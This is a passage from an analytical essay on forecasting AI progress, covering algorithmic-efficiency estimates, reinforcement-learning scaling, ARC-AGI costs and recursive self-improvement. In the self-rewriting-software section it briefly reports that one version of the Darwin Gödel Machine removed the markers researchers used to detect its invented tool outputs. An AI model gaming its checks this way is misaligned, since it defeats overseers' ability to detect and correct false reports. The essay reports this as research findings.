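The Rosetta Stone paper uses a different approach, which compares models within a single family. Developers train the members of a family with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the differences between them show how much compute alone adds. This gives $k$. Whatever the newest leading models gain beyond that must come from better methods. That gain, $\Delta b$, averages 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

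$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress. But $k$ comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain and a 47% share of progress for methods, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain and a 73% share. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

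An even simpler method is to find the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he reports that the minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, with a weighted average of 57. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000.

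A commenter on the full post thought that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high numbers. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections remain. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, which this measure doesn't count. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

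Scher measures how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing capability. These developers know that the result is possible and can often train on a stronger model's output, which are advantages the leader didn't have. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The teacher had to exist first, so distillation is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed compute budget.

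Comparisons between individual models can also be very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI probably already had better methods than xAI. The gap is unlikely to reflect one month of progress, since a fivefold gain every month would amount to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

### Gains that need scale

Most of these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as a single number, which implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small experiment as in a frontier training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern transformer and comparing the results with an LSTM, the main language model design before the transformer.

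Most of the tested changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than training the LSTM, whereas multiplying their individual gains would give 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for other innovations brings the total gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of about 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the transformer's larger scaling exponent. Suppose the removable error is $B_1 C^{-\alpha_1}$ with the old method and $B_2 C^{-\alpha_2}$ with the new one. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then

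$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$$

A new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, unless its exponent is larger than the old method's, in which case the factor grows with compute. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times more efficient at a lower one. Ord's claim that better methods only reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor therefore fails for the transformer. It fits the later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which left the exponent almost unchanged.

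They also found that the advantage of Chinchilla's training recipe over Kaplan's grows with scale. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the transformer accounted for only about 20% of the gains over nine years.

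It is hard to say how much progress came from compute and how much from methods, because neither would have produced the same gain alone. The measured rate of improvement in methods also depends on the method chosen for comparison. If developers keep using one modern design and only add compute, their methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

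Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters in a transformer, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also didn't test changes in training data, which may matter a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author, compares the gains from newer model designs with the gains from replacing GPT-2's style of web text with carefully filtered modern data. Under what they call a naive interpretation of the result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

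| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Tested and published changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Depends on the reference method |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Progress in time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability at the frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
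| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the overall estimate |

Some estimates agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all imply that better methods halve the compute needed every six to eight months, but one of them, *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them.

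Scher's range is the most relevant for predicting when competitors will match an existing model. To predict the next frontier model, I would start closer to the 6- to 10-fold range and expect a lower figure if compute stopped growing.

### If time horizons follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues don't have to separate compute from methods, because in their model compute also drives the search for better methods. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times algorithmic efficiency $A$:

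$$Y \propto (A\,C)^{\gamma}$$

They derive this form from the observation that OpenAI's research compute and METR's time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from about 2019 to 2025. If algorithmic efficiency keeps pace with research compute, those constant rates imply that $\gamma$ is also constant, and progress is then proportional to the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. The evidence for the estimate of $\gamma = 0.454$ is therefore thin.

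It does allow a simple check on algorithmic efficiency. A seven-month doubling time makes horizons about 3.3 times longer each year. With $\gamma = 0.454$, that requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold, which leaves roughly 3.5-fold for better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a delay from 2029 to 2033 for month-long tasks. The delay would be longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows. The delays are also very sensitive to the shape of the curve. When they allowed $\gamma$ to decline as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

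Extrapolating without a slowdown gives a very different result. The Rosetta Stone paper projects a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Part of the difference arises because that projection starts from a trend in which horizons double every four to five months instead of every seven.

### The faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which started ahead and improved two to three times as fast.

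Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers usually train them for. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

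The Rosetta Stone paper also found that progress roughly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. It estimated that the turning point was April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out, which is a reason for caution about the cause. Another reason is that the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

If horizons now double every four months, they grow eightfold a year. With $\gamma = 0.454$, effective compute would have to grow almost 100-fold a year, and at least a 20-fold gain would have to come from better methods. Epoch AI estimates in its review that early reasoning models brought a one-off efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on some tests, which explains part of the speed-up. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which the formula leaves out. The trend since 2024 is too fast to fit Whitfill and colleagues'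 original numbers, but it doesn't show that methods now improve without compute.

GPT-5 is harder to explain with scaling laws based on training compute. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. Yet it scored 0.56 units higher on the Rosetta Stone scale, about as much as the frontier normally improves in a year. Someone forecasting from the size of training runs alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse. The theory that horizons follow compute could still be right, because it covers the compute used for research as well as the final training run.

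### How well reinforcement learning scales

The faster trend may not last if improving models through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement-learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

He got this from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart plots scores on a school mathematics contest against reinforcement learning compute in one half and inference compute in the other. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but the spacing shows that each covers about a hundredfold range. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take four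 tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

The different score ranges didn't distort this comparison much, even though scores flatten near 0% and 100%. On the stretched scale, the inference gain is 2.8 and the reinforcement-learning gain is 1.4, which is the same ratio as before. Ord also checked a later OpenAI chart, in which four tenfold increases took the score from about 26% to 88%. This agrees reasonably well, and on the stretched scale the factor is about 4,500 instead of 10,000.

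Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a good deal at first because developers had done so little of it. If it uses a fraction $r$ of the compute used in pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text), then using ten times as much multiplies the total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by only 1.09 when $r$ is 1%, but by 5.5 when the two stages are equal. xAI suggested in July 2025 that the stages were equal for Grok 4. Ord estimated that developers had by then increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. From equal stages, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000. He thought there might be one more cheap jump after GPT-5. He later said in the discussion thread that he expected developers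 to return to some extra pre-training and combine it with reinforcement learning and inference.

In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Denain agrees that extra inference often gives better returns on tasks a model can already solve. But he doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read it from a few points on a chart without numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study Denain cites, an improved form of reinforcement learning more than doubled the slope of a standard form, though the study used much less compute than OpenAI did. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make this stage of training more efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

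Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it worked. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks, because no amount of inference would have been enough to do them. Denain's objections make the exact figure unreliable, but Ord's point that reinforcement learning started with little compute doesn't depend on it. If developers now use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, they can no longer scale up reinforcement learning tenfold with little increase in total training compute, whatever the slope.

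The measurements so far don't show whether this has slowed progress. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before a correction in March lowered estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, where METR's measurements become unreliable. If horizons have since grown more slowly, the current tasks may be too short to show it.

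The Epoch Capabilities Index has a longer range, and its rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 is based partly on many models released after Ord's essay. But that rate is an average, so it could hide a recent slowdown. The newest and hardest benchmarks also have few high scores so far, so their estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high. The index is least certain for the most capable models because their scores depend most on those benchmarks.

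## Judging whether inefficiency counts against general intelligence

Scaling trends include every gain in capability, no matter how many resources it required. But under some definitions of intelligence, a system could match people on every test and still fall short of general intelligence because it used too many resources. A forecaster who accepts such a definition needs to know which resources matter.

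### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet introduced the puzzles that o3 later solved and argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game from scratch, which takes a general ability to learn, whereas a chess computer's skill may have been supplied by its programmers.

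Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on doing so. The sum covers every course of training $C$ that brings the system to that level, weighted by its probability $p_C$. The three quantities in the fraction are:

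- priors $P$, the part of the solution that the system contains before training
- experience $E$, the relevant information in the training that is new to the system
- generalisation difficulty $G$, the part of the solution that neither the untrained system nor the simplest program that fits the training examples contains.

Chollet measures what a system starts with, what it learns and what it has to work out, all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. A system that starts with 200 bits, learns 300 and has to work out the other 500 scores $0.5/(0.2+0.3) = 1$. Another that starts with 700, learns 200 and works out 100 scores $0.1/(0.7+0.2) \approx 0.11$. Both solve the task, but the first scores nine times higher.

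Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's puzzle test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a practical substitute. Each puzzle follows a different rule, comes with about three worked examples, and requires only the basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes that young children have.

Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence doesn't include compute. He thought efficiency with information was the most useful goal for researchers, though he lists computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. On his definition, a costly success is weaker evidence of intelligence than a cheap one only if the money bought training data or built-in knowledge. Money spent on longer reasoning doesn't lower the score. OpenAI's two o3 runs used the same model and the same worked examples, and the expensive run solved more puzzles,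 so by this formula the extra compute, if anything, made the system more intelligent.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, now has a broader view of efficiency. It says on its leaderboard that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

### Definitions that count only results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure for an agent $\pi$ is

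$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more.

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on computing resources in a definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

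Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both reward learning quickly from data, and neither penalises using compute, so they are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly in how they treat built-in knowledge. An enormous table of prepared answers could do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends only on behaviour, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's because it would have nothing left to work out.

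A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That is enough for a forecaster, who mainly needs to know what each kind of inefficiency predicts.

A system that needs a lot of data for each new skill will probably do badly where data are scarce. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that by 2025 AI could reliably automate tasks if its training covered the field well and someone could check the results. They say human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way.

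A system that needs a lot of compute for each answer is expensive, which limits who can use it, but it may handle as many kinds of task as a more efficient one. Inefficiency with data is therefore better evidence against generality than inefficiency with compute. The exception is brute-force search, because the number of possibilities can grow so fast that slightly harder problems exceed any compute budget. ARC Prize denied that o3 was only doing brute-force search, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 the same results.

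### Efficient in one resource, wasteful in another

CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, uses very little data. It is not trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

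NVARC, the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, has the opposite strengths. It solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first test, at $0.20 per puzzle. But its developers used a lot of artificially generated training data. Chollet's formula counts that preparation against NVARC and gives no credit for its low running cost.

Compute per puzzle can also vary greatly for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

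### From $4,560 to 52 cents

The cost of high scores on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen sharply since o3's result in December 2024. News reports such as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* give the original cost of o3's high-compute run as about $3,000 a puzzle. This is close to the figure implied by the first public prices. ARC Prize priced the cheaper run at $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and the high-compute run used 172 times as much compute, which works out to about $2,900 a puzzle. The table uses the current estimates for the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

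| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, low compute | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44, unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025). The result in the last row is associated with Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The puzzle sets appear to match because, according to Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize reports leading scores only on unpublished puzzles and tests companies' models on the semi-private set.

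Between o3's high-compute run and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost fell about 8,800-fold, or about 5,800-fold from the original $3,000. Either figure implies a fall of roughly a thousandfold a year or more, far faster than the average on other tests. But o3's own low-compute run cost only $27. The 8,800-fold fall is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{4{,}560}{0.52} = \frac{4{,}560}{26.80} \times \frac{26.80}{0.52} \approx 170 \times 52$$

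The figure of 170 is the extra cost of o3's high-compute run. A later system that scored well on its first few attempts did not need those extra samples. The figure of 52 comes from comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with a run that was already fairly economical.

The fall in price is smaller when the scores compared are equal. Gemini 3 Pro matched the score of the cheaper o3 run 11 months later for about one fifty-fourth of the price, a fall of nearly 80-fold a year. The *Addendum* used an older price for that o3 run, $200 a puzzle, which would make the fall about 400-fold. At a score of 87.5%, the fall to Deep Think's presumed price is about 100-fold.

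These results show that such puzzles don't inherently require thousands of dollars of compute. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost is about a tenth of the $5 that ARC Prize paid people. In 2024, ARC Prize predicted that AI would soon compete with human work on cost, and it was right for this test.

The results don't establish that one method became thousands of times more efficient, because the systems come from different companies and had different training. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize didn't test a version without that training. The Decoder reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025, a different version, scored only 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, so for a while customers couldn't buy the December result.

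Newer models may also have had more exposure to the test. ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's correct colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it helped.

If developers train a model on many similar puzzles, the model may need less search to solve the next one. Some of the cost then moves from inference to training, which the price per puzzle doesn't include. The model also starts with more prior knowledge, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% may have required less generalisation than o3's 75.7%. The best check is a new test that developers haven't had time to prepare for.

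### Carrying the ability to a harder test

ARC-AGI-2, launched in early 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. Between two and ten ordinary people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. But The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* gives the average human score as 60%.

The released o3's score fell from 53% to under 3% on puzzles of the same kind, which is much better evidence against its generality than its price was. The reasoning approach still improved quickly, as these results from late 2025 show.

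| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's software uses a refinement loop, in which a model repeatedly produces, checks and revises an answer. The loop added 23 points at 38 times the cost. According to Poetiq, it brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 a puzzle. With GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported 75%, above the average human score. A critic objected that the approach was specific to ARC and might not work elsewhere.

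By early 2026, an updated Deep Think had reached 84.6%, a score ARC Prize verified. Chollet and colleagues had written in January that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while high efficiency still required new science and ideas. Deep Think's score supports the claim about accuracy, but the claim about efficiency is harder to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost of 52 cents on ARC-AGI-1, unless Google found new ideas very quickly or the low cost came from familiarity with the test. Chollet and colleagues were also judging progress towards an open, reproducible solution, which Gemini is not.

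### Fewer moves than people on ARC-AGI-3

In early 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in which players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with the two harnesses described earlier. ARC Prize calls the plain harness Standard. The other, called Provider Adapter, preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
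|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In these rows, greater reasoning effort lowered the total cost, probably because more reasoning before each move led to fewer wasted moves. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens. Much of the apparent inefficiency therefore came from the surrounding software, and OpenAI removed that part without changing the model.

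OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first with the official one. The objection is reasonable, because human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies' models, because it gives every model the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8%, though many reports used 99.9%.

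With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level, on average, than the human baseline. That baseline, the median for people who completed the level, is demanding. Astra's efficiency in moves was the bigger surprise, because ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could complete. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

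The number of moves is the closest these tests come to measuring experience in Chollet's formula, but it leaves out everything Astra learned in training and any thinking between moves. Astra was far less economical with money. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed, so the $17,332 run cost as much as paying people to complete about 975 games.

In a comment for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model's performance a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize is still "not claiming that it is AGI" because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, not because of the cost. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

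Introducing new tests may look like moving the goalposts, but it is consistent with ARC Prize's 2024 criterion, under which AI doesn't count as general intelligence until people run out of easy tasks it can't do. Forecasters can therefore track how long each new test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about a year before Deep Think's 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months before Astra. This trend favours forecasts that general intelligence will arrive sooner, although the leading companies only began to report ARC scores routinely in 2025, and their attention probably shortened the life of the later tests.

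### The argument from the brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize calculates that it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute test session, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Thirty years of brain activity, including all the learning a person does in that time, would cost about $1,050 at the same price.

The human brain has general intelligence and runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature requires general intelligence to use more. Present AI systems might therefore come to need far less power. An H100 chip alone is rated at up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, though one chip can serve many users at once.

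ARC Prize considers the brain's energy use a closer comparison with AI than the fees it paid people. But the price of using Astra also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, so comparing it with the price of the brain's energy makes the physical gap look larger than it is. The brain's energy use should be compared with the electricity the AI uses, and the price of the AI with people's wages.

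The 20-watt figure also leaves out the natural selection that shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. People inherit the results of that process. Chollet's definition allows for this by counting innate knowledge among a system's priors. He designed ARC around knowledge close to what people are born with, which AI systems have to get from their developers or their training.

It is hard to say how much of evolution's search developers would have to repeat. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't store detailed solutions to many problems. But even a short set of instructions for building a good learner may take an enormous search to find. Evolution's search is more like training compute, while the brain's 20 watts are mostly like inference compute. The brain's efficiency is therefore evidence of how little power general intelligence could run on,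 but much weaker evidence of how much compute it would take to develop.

Forecasters also can't use this argument to predict a date. Brains ran on 20 watts in 1956, when researchers held the first conference on artificial intelligence, so the same savings were physically possible then. Some of those savings may depend on different hardware, because brains store and process information in the same place, while today's chips use a lot of energy moving it around. If the running cost had to fall 10,000-fold, that would take four years at tenfold a year and about 23 years at 1.5-fold. Knowing that brains run on 20 watts doesn't help a forecaster choose between those rates.

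## Judging whether a costly system speeds up its own improvement

An AI system that costs far more to run than a person costs to employ will find few buyers. Its developer may still want to run it, because its output could train or design a cheaper and better successor. Forecasters who wait for an affordable product would then notice the progress late. This is the strongest argument for treating an unaffordable result as a sign that general intelligence is near. The argument's strength depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

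### Training a cheaper model on expensive answers

The simplest version of the loop has four steps.

1. The developer gives a model hard problems and lets it search for answers, by making many attempts or reasoning at great length.
2. A checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs, picks out the correct answers.
3. The developer trains a new model on those answers, which is a form of distillation. The new model can then produce quickly what the old one found only by searching.
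4. The new model searches in its turn. It starts from better guesses, so it can solve harder problems for the same money.

The cost of the search therefore becomes part of the training cost.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, an early example from 2017, learned Go without any human games. Before each move in its practice games, it used a neural network to guide 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves these simulations favored and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million practice games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

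A longer run shows how much the network learned from search. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, it played almost as strongly as the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which needed search to reach its rating of 3,144.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, applied the same idea to OpenAI's o1 in a LessWrong comment in January 2025. He argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reached a right answer, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remained. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold the expensive o1-pro instead of using the compute to produce more training data. He was inferring this as an outsider, since OpenAI hadn't described its training in that detail.

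The o3 result gives a rough idea of the cost. A developer with a reliable checker would try the cheap setting first and use the expensive one only on the failures. The cheap run left about 24 of the 100 puzzles unsolved. Retrying those at $4,560 each would cost about $111,000 and solve perhaps 12 more, or roughly $9,400 per extra solution. Ten thousand such solutions would cost $94 million. A large laboratory could justify spending that if a model learned something from the hard answers that it didn't learn from the cheap ones.

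The weak point in a system's self-improvement is checking its answers. The rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can test a program or a proof. Few checks that reliable exist for a business plan or a historian's theory, and a model that trains on its own unchecked answers learns its mistakes too.

### Systems that rewrite software

A system can also improve its successor by changing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It can change its tools, its instructions and the way it organises its work, but its underlying language model stays the same. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose and write a change to itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. The archive also keeps weaker agents, in case they lead to better ones later.

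After 80 rounds, the system's score on a set of SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. In a comparison run where the agent that wrote the changes was kept fixed, scores still rose, but by less, so only part of the gain came from the system getting better at improving itself. The project also illustrated the problem with checkers. When the researchers asked the system to stop inventing the output of its tools, one version removed the markers they used to detect the inventions.

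AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google didn't publish what the runs cost.

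In AlphaEvolve's second result, Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But the two percentages imply that the calculation it improved took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making that calculation instantaneous would shorten training by only about 5%. To go beyond that, the system would have to find savings elsewhere, and a Gemini trained 1% faster is hardly any better at finding them.

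### When a loop sustains itself

Suppose that the first round of improvement brings a gain $G$, and that each round makes possible another round $q$ times as large. If $q$ is less than 1, the total is

$$G + qG + q^2G + \dots = \frac{G}{1-q}$$

In the model, the total stays below 2.5 times the first round when $q = 0.6$, however long the loop runs, but grows without limit when $q = 1.1$.

| Ratio $q$ | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
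|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | none |

The totals are multiples of the first round. If the first round halves the compute needed for some task, a loop with a ratio of 0.6 will eventually reduce it about 5.7-fold. With a ratio of 1.1, ten rounds reduce it about 60,000-fold.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and calls it a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for how many people each patient infects. He points out that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. If the first round brings a gain of 1% and the ratio is 1.1, the eleventh round still brings only 2.6%. He adds that progress can be rapid even below the threshold. If the first round brings a tenfold gain and the ratio is 0.6, the total gain is more than 300-fold.

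Progress per year also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If gains grow by 10% a round but each round takes 20% longer than the last, progress per year slows down. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds would in theory fit into ten years, though real systems would hit physical limits first.

People often call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI), but some use the term for any feedback from a technology to its own development, and others only for full automation. Even full automation won't speed up progress if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

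Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition in quantities that researchers could measure. In their main calculation, the loop sustains an acceleration without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The left-hand side plays the part of $q$. Its three factors are:

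- $g_A/g_R$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI labour
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the points gained from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency.

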